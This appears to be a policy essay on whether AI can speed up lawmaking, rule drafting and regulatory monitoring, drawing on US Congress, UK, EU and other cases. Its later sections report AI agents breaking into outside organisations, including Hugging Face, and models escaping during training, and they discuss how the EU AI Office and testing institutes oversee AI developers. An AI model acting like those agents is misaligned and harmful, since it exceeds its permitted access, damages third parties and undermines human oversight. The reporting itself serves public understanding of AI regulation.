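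Concentrated interests explain why such defeats are common. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that a rule requiring human review of refused claims would cost an insurer 20 million a year and save a million policyholders 30 each, a net benefit of 10 million a year. The insurer has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, but few policyholders will spend an afternoon defending it to save 30. The legislature would face the same lobbying even if it could write the rule in a day instead of a month.

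One reply is that capacity and willingness affect each other. Opponents of AI rules often argue that the government would handle them badly, so a government that was visibly good at regulating might win more support for them. Critics answer that improving competence across a whole government takes years, and public trust would follow later still. That makes it a poor route to AI rules if time is short. Vaintrob herself accepts that polarisation, poor judgement and selfish choices also affect how well a government responds.

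SB 1047 offers some evidence for each side. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, which is at least partly a question of knowledge. He also asked experts to study the subject, and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law that mostly requires transparency. A cynic could say that the lobbyists won and the expert review gave Newsom political cover.

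Political will seems to matter most for whether a strong rule passes, and capacity for whether it works afterwards. Even if the legislature requires proper review, a regulator with ten inspectors can't check 200,000 refusals. AI could help a lot with those checks. Faster drafting does little about the imbalance Olson described, but AI delegates might reduce it. If policyholders could join a campaign without spending time or money, a million people with 30 each at stake could become an organised group. But the insurer would also use AI, and has more money to spend on it.

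### Would AI remove the slowness?

Drafting and analysis take up only part of the time it takes to make a rule, so AI cannot remove most of the delay by speeding up those stages alone. Institutions can also be slow to act on what an AI system finds. Bullock and colleagues describe an evaluation of a system that flagged fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the flags and following them up.

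If a department that inspects firms can deal with 50 a month, an AI system that flags 1,000 firms instead of 100 only makes the queue longer. The system might help by ranking the firms so that inspectors start with the worst 50, but it can't give the department the staff or authority to close the other 950 cases. An institution gets faster overall only if it changes the steps that follow the AI's work.

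Bullock and colleagues also describe an experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those using AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average, and the quality of their work was over 40% higher than that of a control group. But on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, using it made their work worse. The experiment was in 2023, and current tools may do considerably better. The gains may not carry over to governments, though, because the consultants didn't have to wait for a court, a finance ministry or a coalition partner.

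Purchasing may be a better candidate for AI than lawmaking. Officials who buy goods and services fill in long templates, assemble evaluation panels, answer routine questions from bidders and keep records. Most of this work slows purchasing down without improving it, and AI could do much of it while officials keep the final decision. Using AI this way would also shorten one of the delays that stop agencies from getting AI tools.

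### Does the gain exceed the added risk?

Vaintrob claims that gradual adoption is significantly safer than a rapid scale-up later. Critics reply that she speculates without evidence, and they ask why a highly visible failure would make a government adopt AI. Supporters have a good answer, which is that the failure need not involve AI. A foreign state might break into government computers, or an agency might miss an attack because its staff worked too slowly. The emergency COVID-19 rules also offer some indirect evidence that institutions are less careful when they rush.

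But starting early has drawbacks that Vaintrob does not weigh carefully. Today's tools are worse than next year's will be, and Forethought itself suggests that it sometimes makes sense to wait until AI can do a job cheaply. An agency that builds its procedures around a weak tool may have to rebuild them. Her strongest recommendations avoid this problem, because well-organised data and staff who can test AI systems stay useful whichever tool comes next.

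Another objection is that government purchases fund AI companies and so speed up the technology that causes the problem. Supporters answer that private customers and investors provide far more money. Buying a few drafting tools probably has little effect, but military contracts could have more.

Critics point out that governments often act against the people they govern, so a more effective government is not always a better one. For example, software that searches company filings for wrongly refused insurance claims has much in common with software that searches messages for people planning a strike. Supporters reply that having almost no effective government during rapid change would be worse. This is a fair answer to people who oppose all adoption, but it does not help a legislature decide whether the police should have the same tools as the insurance regulator.

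Because of this, nobody can settle premise 4 for "AI in government" as a whole. The answer depends on who gets the tool, who can inspect its results and whether people outside the state also gain strength. A court tool that also helps claimants prepare their cases strengthens both the state and people outside it, while a surveillance system strengthens only the state. It is also uncertain whether officials who depend on AI would still be willing to restrict it.

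Vaintrob's proposals to hire technical staff, repair data systems and test AI before using it depend least on the disputed premises. A government that concluded AI tools were too risky would still need technical staff to regulate the companies that sell those tools.

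## Can AI help legislatures and agencies write laws and rules faster?

AI should have its best chance of saving institutions time in drafting, because current models produce text easily. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. Legislatures and agencies in several countries have since begun using such tools, but few have measured whether this saves time.

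### What a drafting tool does

Suppose a legislator wants insurers to have a person review every refused claim. Her drafter first has to find the existing law, which may be spread across an insurance act, a consumer act and several court rulings. Search software finds the passages closest in meaning to the drafter's question, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. The drafter can check whether each citation supports the answer, but it is harder to tell whether the search missed any relevant law.

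A model can then write a plausible clause in seconds, but the clause has to settle questions the legislator may never have considered, such as whether a partial payment counts as a refusal, or whether the duty covers claims that customers filed before the law took effect. A human drafter usually notices these questions while writing and asks about them, while a model will often pick an answer without asking.

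Most bills change existing acts through instructions such as "strike 'a reasonable time' and insert '30 days'". Comparison software applies the instructions to the current act and shows the result. A reference checker looks up each section the bill cites and lists any that don't exist. Software can compute the right answer for both jobs, but not how a law on refused claims ought to read.

The US House of Representatives already has a tool, the Comparative Print Suite, that shows how a bill would change the US Code, the compilation of general federal laws. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, the tool returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. Lawyers therefore know which changes to check by hand. A chatbot's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so lawyers can't reliably tell which ones to check.

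### The office that writes the House's bills

The Office of the Legislative Counsel is a nonpartisan group of lawyers who turn House members' ideas into bills. In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills they had written with ChatGPT or Claude. A person who has advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend more time fixing these bills than it would take to write them from scratch. Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office, according to The Next Web's summary of the report.

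The errors they described look small but can change a law's effects. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to choose between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. A 1,000-dollar credit can cut a family's tax bill by 1,000 dollars, while a 1,000-dollar deduction saves a family in the 22% bracket only 220. Another person described a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states and so shuts Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. AI also gets references to existing statutes wrong.

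A lawyer can fix a wrong reference by looking it up, but when a bill contains the word "deduction", only the sponsor knows whether she meant it, and her staff may never have considered the question. The lawyer has to ask the sponsor, as any lawyer writing the bill would have done at the start.

The Legislative Counsel's office was already short of time before anyone used AI to write bills. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that members introduced 6,536 bills in the Congress of 2015–2016 and 10,564 in that of 2023–2024. About four-fifths of that increase had happened by the Congress of 2021–2022, when members introduced 9,709 bills. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that Congress. In 2023–2024 the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each one introduced, and 21,484 amendments.

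It has grown from 47 lawyers in 2018 to 78 in 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1 in April 2025, and more than half now have less than ten years of service. Burke described a "training bottleneck" in which the lawyers who know an area of law best must also train the newcomers in it. An office that receives many AI drafts would need those same experienced lawyers to check them.

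The office does not yet appear to be flooded with requests. Burke reported, in a figure cited by Politico, that requests rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress, which began in January 2025, compared with the same period two years earlier. But in March 2026 Burke testified that the office had received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months, only 5.7% more than the 21,979 in the same period of the previous Congress. If both sets of figures count the same thing, then in the 11 months after the early rush the office received about 6% fewer requests than in the same months of the previous Congress.

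AI may still have added work that this count misses, because a bad draft and a good one each count as one request. In March Burke wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, and that text from outside, whether written by people or computers, often took much longer to review. Politico's interviews came five months later, when more staff may have been using AI. Even so, the claim that fixing a draft takes longer than writing one rests on one anonymous adviser, and the office has published no records of hours that could confirm it.

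Much of the AI-written text comes from people with little training in drafting. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* traces how this came about in tax law. For much of the postwar period, members of Congress first agreed on a policy in outline. The office's chief tax drafter, Ward Hussey, then questioned committee staff about what they wanted and what would follow from it before writing the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to demand legislative text before it debated a proposal, and outside groups supplied more of it. AI makes it even easier to write the text before anyone has worked out the policy. The post also describes a more hopeful possibility, that drafters could use AI in repeated conversation to raise the kind of questions Hussey used to ask.

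Burke's office has created a "formatting only" track for clients who want their text laid out correctly without legal review. The track saves the office time, and it seems reasonable for a bill that a member introduces only to make a point. But it would also let a staff member put an AI-written bill into official form without any lawyer reading it. According to Politico, no bill that either chamber has voted on so far has turned out to be entirely AI-written.

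### Bill summaries

In tests for Congress, AI models rarely produced acceptable summaries of bills, even though summarising a bill looks easier than writing one. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm, has a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries. In 2024 its interim director hoped to use AI for them "soon", FedScoop reported at the time. In June 2026 his successor, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) describes lawmakers as "stunned". Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that there were 3,000 AI summaries, which would mean that fewer than 90 passed.

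This is the largest test of AI on legislative text that any of these institutions has reported, and its result is poor. The result probably understates what the best current models can do, because some of the six models were presumably one or two years old by the time of the hearing. The pass rate also doesn't show how much time the summaries could have saved, because a summary that needs only a corrected date counts as a failure just like one that needs a complete rewrite.

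Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, argues that the service demands too much accuracy from AI. A senior library official had said in March that the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson argues that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive new platform would sit unused while the backlog remained. Aubrey Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff to use AI, and she was asking Congress to fund an office for similar training.

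She has a point about the backlog. Most of the missing summaries concern bills that never reach a vote, and the alternative to an imperfect summary is often no summary, or one from a chatbot. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* notes that Representative Keith Self's office has built its own AI tool to summarise newly introduced bills. The day before the hearing, critics of Representative Anna Paulina Luna had attacked her over an amendment summary from her office that contained the words "Claude responded". On the other hand, members rely on the research service's summaries because they don't have to check them, and they would have to if some were unreliable.

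Donfried told the committee that because AI can't yet produce the summary, the service has split the work into steps and is looking for those that AI can do. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* gives her example, a tool that flags bills heading for a vote so that analysts can summarise those first. If the tool misses one, the analysts will find out when the House schedules the vote. The service plans to spend 12 months comparing five AI products in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

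### When an AI draft saves time

The verification cost of a draft is the time and skill that someone needs to check and correct it. Let w be the hours a drafter needs to write a document herself, g the hours she needs to get a draft out of an AI tool, and c the hours she needs to check and correct that draft. The tool saves her time only if

g + c < w

If the tool also multiplies the number of documents by k, the total workload falls only if k × (g + c) is less than w.

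Suppose an office writes 100 bills a year at 10 hours each, or 1,000 hours in total. Members' staff then start sending in AI drafts, so the office spends no time generating them (g = 0), and its lawyers need 6 hours to check each one. The same 100 bills now take 600 hours. But members who can produce a bill in an afternoon will submit more of them. The saving disappears once submissions grow by two-thirds, and if they double to 200, the office needs 1,200 hours, 20% more than before AI. If Politico's source is right and a draft takes, say, 12 hours to fix, the office needs 1,200 hours even with no extra bills.

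The office in this example processes twice as many bills, but Congress mostly doesn't need the extra ones. Fewer than 300 of the bills introduced in 2023–2024 became law, so many of the extra hours would go to bills with little chance of passing. Each member who sends a draft saves staff time, while everyone else in the queue waits longer.

A bad AI draft can waste more of an office's time than it takes to read, even though the office can always ignore it and write its own from the sponsor's instructions. A lawyer may spend several hours on repairs before learning how bad the draft is, and the sponsor may want to keep the draft's wording.

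Errors that survive the check also take time to fix later. Suppose fixing one through an amending bill takes 50 hours, and that 1 in 100 handwritten bills contains such an error, compared with 10 in 100 AI drafts after a 6-hour check. The expected repair time is half an hour for a handwritten bill and 5 hours for an AI draft. Including the initial work, the total is 10.5 hours for the handwritten bill and 11 for the AI draft, so later repairs cancel out the 4 hours saved at the start. These figures are only an illustration, but an office that timed its lawyers and ignored later repairs would report a large saving.

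Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes a similar limit for agencies in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Ascher thinks they should not use AI where checking the output would take about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can readily check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one court decision by reading the decision. To check that the rule fits all relevant decisions, she would have to find them all herself. Ascher adds that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff have time to review.

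### What the UK trials found

In 2025 the UK government published two evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, both covering the last months of 2024. The Government Digital Service gave the assistant to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, a little under 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The Department for Business and Trade tested it with 1,000 licences and found no solid evidence that the time users saved had made them more productive.

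The larger of the two evaluations relied on what users said about their own time. The department asked staff to record their use and also watched some people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, though they saved very little time on the emails. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correction. They were slower and less accurate at spreadsheet analysis, although users in the department had reported saving time on data analysis.

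People seem to notice the minutes a tool saves them and overlook the minutes they or their colleagues spend fixing its output. The observed tasks therefore deserve more weight, though the department observed few people and the assistant has improved since 2024. Neither trial tested legal drafting, where mistakes are harder to fix. An official can correct an email by sending another one, but can't correct an act of parliament that way.

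### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Department of Transportation has gone furthest in planning to let AI write rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department intended to use Gemini, Google's model. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for review by OIRA, a White House office, within 30 days, and expected Gemini to produce a first draft in 20 minutes or less. "We want good enough", he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* calls for extreme scepticism towards plans on this scale, because genuine review would generally rule them out.

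In December 2025, more than 100 staff watched a demonstration in which the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing rules. He typed in a topic's keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the content of preambles, the explanations that agencies publish with their rules, as "word salad".

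Courts take preambles more seriously. US law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the reasons are inadequate. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled on these grounds against one of the Transportation Department's own agencies, which had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly explaining why it would not simply require airbags. The Court applied the same standard to repealing a rule as to making one.

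The U.S. Department of Transportation may also lack people to check the drafts. ProPublica reported that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, after President Trump returned to office. In its *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025), published three months before the Gemini story, the department acknowledged that it lacked some of the technical capabilities it needed to use AI on a large scale.

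Outsiders can't easily tell what has happened to the plan. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. By August 2026 the department's published AI plans listed a tool that sorts public comments and judges whether they are favourable, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report. That is a much smaller task than writing rules. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't compare AI-drafted rules with others for speed or quality.

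Other agencies have also announced more than they have put into practice. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed the 82 entries in the Environmental Protection Agency's list of AI uses and called adoption "much more aspirational than real". Many of the current uses are for scheduling, comparing documents or answering technical support questions.

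### Could a court strike down an AI-drafted rule?

Former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules that agencies had used AI to make. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives a similar warning in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. He accepts that agencies may use AI, but says a judge can still strike down a rule if they skip required steps to save time. Neither warning includes an example of a rule that a court has overturned for this reason.

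The closest case so far concerns grants. In 2025 two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government argued that the chatbot's answers had only provided context, but the judge held that officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers (Ascher 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

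An agency therefore can't expect to escape responsibility by blaming its software. But the plaintiffs won partly because they had the prompts, which made the discrimination plain. People who challenge a rule rarely get such evidence, because courts normally look only at the official record the agency compiles and presume that officials did their work properly. Dooling argues, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that this presumption made sense when agencies could be assumed to write their own rules. Now a challenger would first have to discover that an agency had used AI, and readers often can't tell.

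A well-written but poorly considered rule might therefore survive a legal challenge, while one with an invented citation would be vulnerable. Legal risk is a better safeguard against careless use of AI than against officials letting a model make their policy choices.

The risk of losing in court still matters for speed. Instant drafting would save 8 months on the illustrative 48-month rule from earlier, but if a court struck the rule down, the agency would need roughly another 40 months to redo it. AI drafting therefore saves time on average only if it raises the chance of losing in court by less than 20 percentage points, and that leaves out the years a lawsuit can take. An agency that aims for "good enough" could plausibly add more risk than that on a controversial rule.

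### Parliaments abroad, Virginia and the Emirates

Most parliaments that use AI have given it narrower tasks. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments and look for signs that members are filing them only to cause delay, which lets staff compare their substance much faster than by hand. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative documents, and has added an internal chatbot. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write first drafts of the explanatory notes that describe what each clause of a bill does.

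Stokel-Walker describes all of these but gives no measured savings for any. The New Zealand choice is still sensible. A drafter who has just written a clause can quickly spot a note that misdescribes it, so c should be low. The note also has less legal weight than the clause.

In Estonia, an AI error checker built by a member of the public flagged a flaw in gambling tax legislation that let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month. AI suits this kind of checking because false alarms can be dismissed quickly. If a checker flags 20 possible problems in a bill and a lawyer needs ten minutes to dismiss each one, the false alarms take just over three hours. Catching one real loophole would be worth far more than that time. The lawyer would still have to do her own review, because the checker could miss flaws.

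In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies to help cut regulation by a third. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, explains that the software gathers laws, regulations and court decisions, and can propose new text with citations. She reports no results from it. Youngkin's announcement claimed that agencies had already cut regulatory requirements by more than a quarter, which is most of his target, without Vulcan's software. This suggests that a firm instruction from the governor mattered more.

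The most ambitious plan is in the United Arab Emirates, where the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. The office would use AI to write laws and suggest amendments to existing ones. Before the system had a track record, the government forecast that lawmaking would take up to 70% less time. A saving of 70% is possible only if the stages that AI speeds up take at least 70% of the total time. That could be true in the Emirates, where the cabinet and the rulers make the laws and the partly elected federal council only advises, but it is very unlikely in a country where elected parties have to compromise and the public has a right to comment.

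AI-written text can also become law without anyone noticing. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a short, apparently harmless ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Lobbyists can use the same tools. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, told McQue that colleagues worry about AI-written amendments reaching a committee chair without passing through the state's drafting lawyers, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

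### Which drafting tasks save time today

No institution has published the figures for g, c and w needed to settle the question, so the judgements below are based on the trials above and on how hard each kind of output is to check.

| Task | What a drafter has to check | Likely to save time now? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions | Changes that the software couldn't place | Yes |
| Checking references | The errors it lists, and whether the right section is cited | Yes |
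| Finding existing law | Each citation, and whether anything is missing | Usually, for someone who knows the field |
| Looking for loopholes | Each doubt that the tool raises | Yes, as an addition to normal review |
| Explanatory notes | Each note against its clause | Probably, if the clause's author checks |
| Official bill summaries | Every statement, and what the summary leaves out | Not yet at the US research service's standard |
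| Whole bills and rules | Every definition, reference and policy choice | No, if the text has to work as law |

Whether AI speeds up the writing of whole bills depends a good deal on who uses it. A tax lawyer who has already settled the policy and asks for three ways of wording one clause can judge them in minutes, because she knows what she is looking for. An intern who asks for a complete tax bill can't judge it, so someone else has to. The House's current arrangement is almost the reverse of what this suggests. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the legislative counsel can't use commercial AI tools. The counsel's office has, however, begun to evaluate Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

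Better models will reduce the work of correcting drafts more than the work of reading them, because a lawyer who is responsible for a bill still has to read all of it, even if she finds only one mistake instead of ten.

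## Can AI help regulators monitor AI companies and their systems?

Current AI may be better suited to monitoring companies than to drafting bills. One wrong definition can ruin a bill, but a tool that flags suspicious companies for inspectors can be useful even when many of its flags are false, as long as someone investigates before the regulator acts.

### From data to penalty

A regulator that wants to stop insurers from refusing valid claims has to collect data on refusals, detect anomalies, rank the suspicious cases, investigate the worst, decide whether an insurer broke the law, and impose a penalty. AI speeds up detection and ranking the most. Software can compare every refusal with every similar claim, which no team of inspectors has time to do. AI can also help investigators search a company's documents.

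To collect the data, regulators need a legal power to demand them or access to the company's systems. A better detection tool is of little use against an insurer that can lawfully withhold its claims records. Decisions and penalties require officials who can hear the company's side and defend the result in court, and administrative law may limit how much of the decision they can hand to software.

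Detection tools also raise more false alarms than their accuracy suggests. Suppose that insurers refuse 200,000 claims a year and that 2% of the refusals, or 4,000, are wrongful. A tool that catches 90% of the wrongful refusals and mistakenly flags 5% of the proper ones would raise 3,600 correct alarms and 9,800 false ones. Only 27% of its alarms would be right, so an alarm alone would not prove that a refusal was wrongful. Inspectors can improve on that rate by starting with the cases the tool ranks as most suspicious.

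### What financial supervisors have gained

Central banks and securities regulators call their monitoring tools supervisory technology, or suptech, which ranges from automated reporting forms to machine learning. The Cambridge SupTech Lab, a research group, counted 171 financial authorities in 107 countries with suptech in live use. Their use of AI is more recent. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* puts the share of supervisors using it at 24.2% in 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026. Only 35 institutions answered in 2026, and the most common use was summarising, which helps staff read but does not detect problems on its own.

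Few supervisors have gone much further. According to S&P Global, 30% of financial institutions have deployed generative AI broadly, compared with 2% of supervisors. A more basic problem is that supervisors often don't know how the industry is using AI. In a Cambridge survey reported in The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, only 24% of authorities collected data on how financial firms use AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Without those data, even an excellent tool could not find a bank that was using AI recklessly. Supervisors may also depend on the same suppliers as the banks. According to PYMNTS, 69% of all respondents to the survey relied on OpenAI.

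These surveys count tools but don't measure whether supervisors catch more misconduct. A 2023 experiment called Project Aurora comes closer. Central-bank researchers created artificial payment data that included money laundering. They compared the usual method, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own data, with machine learning on data from many banks. The machine-learning method found up to three times as much of the laundering and raised up to 80% fewer false alarms. Part of the gain came from combining the banks' data, which real banks can do only where the law allows it.

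### Choosing whom to audit

Tax offices can measure their results more easily, because an audit ends in a sum of money. Marco Battaglini and colleagues tested an algorithm on Italian tax records in 2022. They estimated that the tax office could have detected up to 38% more evasion if it had replaced its least productive 10% of audits with ones the algorithm chose. The money recovered would have risen by less, 29%, because taxpayers don't always pay what an audit finds they owe. These estimates are based on past audits, so the gain in practice might be smaller.

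A targeting tool can also treat people unfairly while doing what its owner asked. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record race. Much of the difference came from how the agency's software chose whom to audit among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. The researchers calculated that the agency would not have audited Black taxpayers at higher rates if it had aimed only to find the most unpaid tax. Customs services choose which shipments to open in a similar way, and must also decide whether to look for the most offences or the most money.

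### When detection outran checking

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI, but it shows what can happen when a government speeds up detection and drops the checks that used to follow. From 2015 the welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. It divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

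Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, even though she owed nothing.

Before Robodebt, officials treated such mismatches as leads and could ask employers for payslips before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to the recipient, who had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The agency went from handling about 20,000 cases a year to sending as many as 20,000 letters a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that the method was lawful, so better software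 alone would not have prevented the scandal.

Inspectors who aren't told why software flagged a case have little to check, and may assume that the software found something. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefits its staff should examine by hand. The model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, and staff were not told why it had picked a particular family. The office wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because officials also applied the law so strictly that a parent could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

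### The EU AI Office

AI developers are harder to supervise than taxpayers because software can learn what tax evasion looks like from decades of past audits, while regulators have hardly any confirmed breaches by AI developers. The EU is now the main test of whether a regulator can supervise them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In extreme cases it can restrict or recall a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

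Counts of the AI Office's staff vary by source and by what they include. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle enforcement. The Commission expects to add about 40 people in 2027, but its call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), makes this depend on the budget and offers initial contracts of one year. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

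The office used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent one set of formal questions, about safety, security and outside testing, to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

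Software could not have removed the main obstacles regulators have faced so far. The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export controls. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the AI Act does not cover research and testing, which is when the recent break-ins happened. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. A court may have to settle this, and until then a company could challenge a request for its test records.

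AI could help regulators most once they have the records. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each took a minute to read, the 36 people in the evaluation unit would need about four working days to read them all, and would have no time in those days to follow up on anything. A model could sort the messages by topic and find the first mention of a target within hours.

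The AI that the Commission has publicly planned is mostly for other jobs. One tender, worth €9.08 million, pays contractors to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and software for testing AI agents, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Another is for a public chatbot to help small companies understand the AI Act. The Commission also has a tool for handling complaints that EU countries are breaking EU law. It searches past material by meaning and drafts replies, according to a document published by the European Ombudsman. The AI Office could use something similar, since it has advertised for paralegals to organise evidence, conduct legal research and track deadlines.

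### Automated testing by public institutes

Public testing institutes already automate much of their work. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing models. Once a researcher has written a task, Inspect can run it hundreds of times on many models and record every step, and another AI model can score the answers. Repeating a test when a company releases a new model therefore takes much less work, but people still have to decide what is worth testing.

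The institutes also have to catch dangers that appear before a model is finished. Some of the recent escapes happened during training, and even thorough testing on the day of a model's release can miss what it did then. In October 2026 the UK institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their most advanced models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

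The UK institute's American counterpart shows how much such monitoring depends on politics. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Faster tests would not help the public if the results stay secret. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

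### Rules that software can check

Another approach is to write rules so that software can do most of the work of complying with them. A person has to judge whether a company has taken "reasonable care". But if a rule instead requires the company to run 40 specified tests before each release and file the results within 72 hours, the company's software can follow it, and the regulator's software can check everything except whether the results are genuine.

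In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that using AI to automate compliance could weaken the usual trade-off between safety and innovation, because a rule that is too expensive today may become cheap if AI does the paperwork. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025). O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying.

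Suppose a reporting rule would prevent 6 million a year in harm but cost companies 10 million to follow, so it isn't worth adopting. If AI cuts the cost to 2 million, the rule becomes worthwhile, and the trigger brings it into force without a new vote. This is one of the few proposals that deal with the speed gap directly, because it would save the years a legislature needs to pass a law. Someone would still have to decide when the trigger's condition is met, and companies would have a reason to insist that their tools aren't ready.

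The proposal fits rules on testing, cybersecurity and disclosure much better than rules meant to keep people involved. If a rule requires a human to review every refused insurance claim, for example, an insurer can't automate the review without breaking the rule, so a legislature that waited for automation to lower the cost of compliance would never bring the rule into force.

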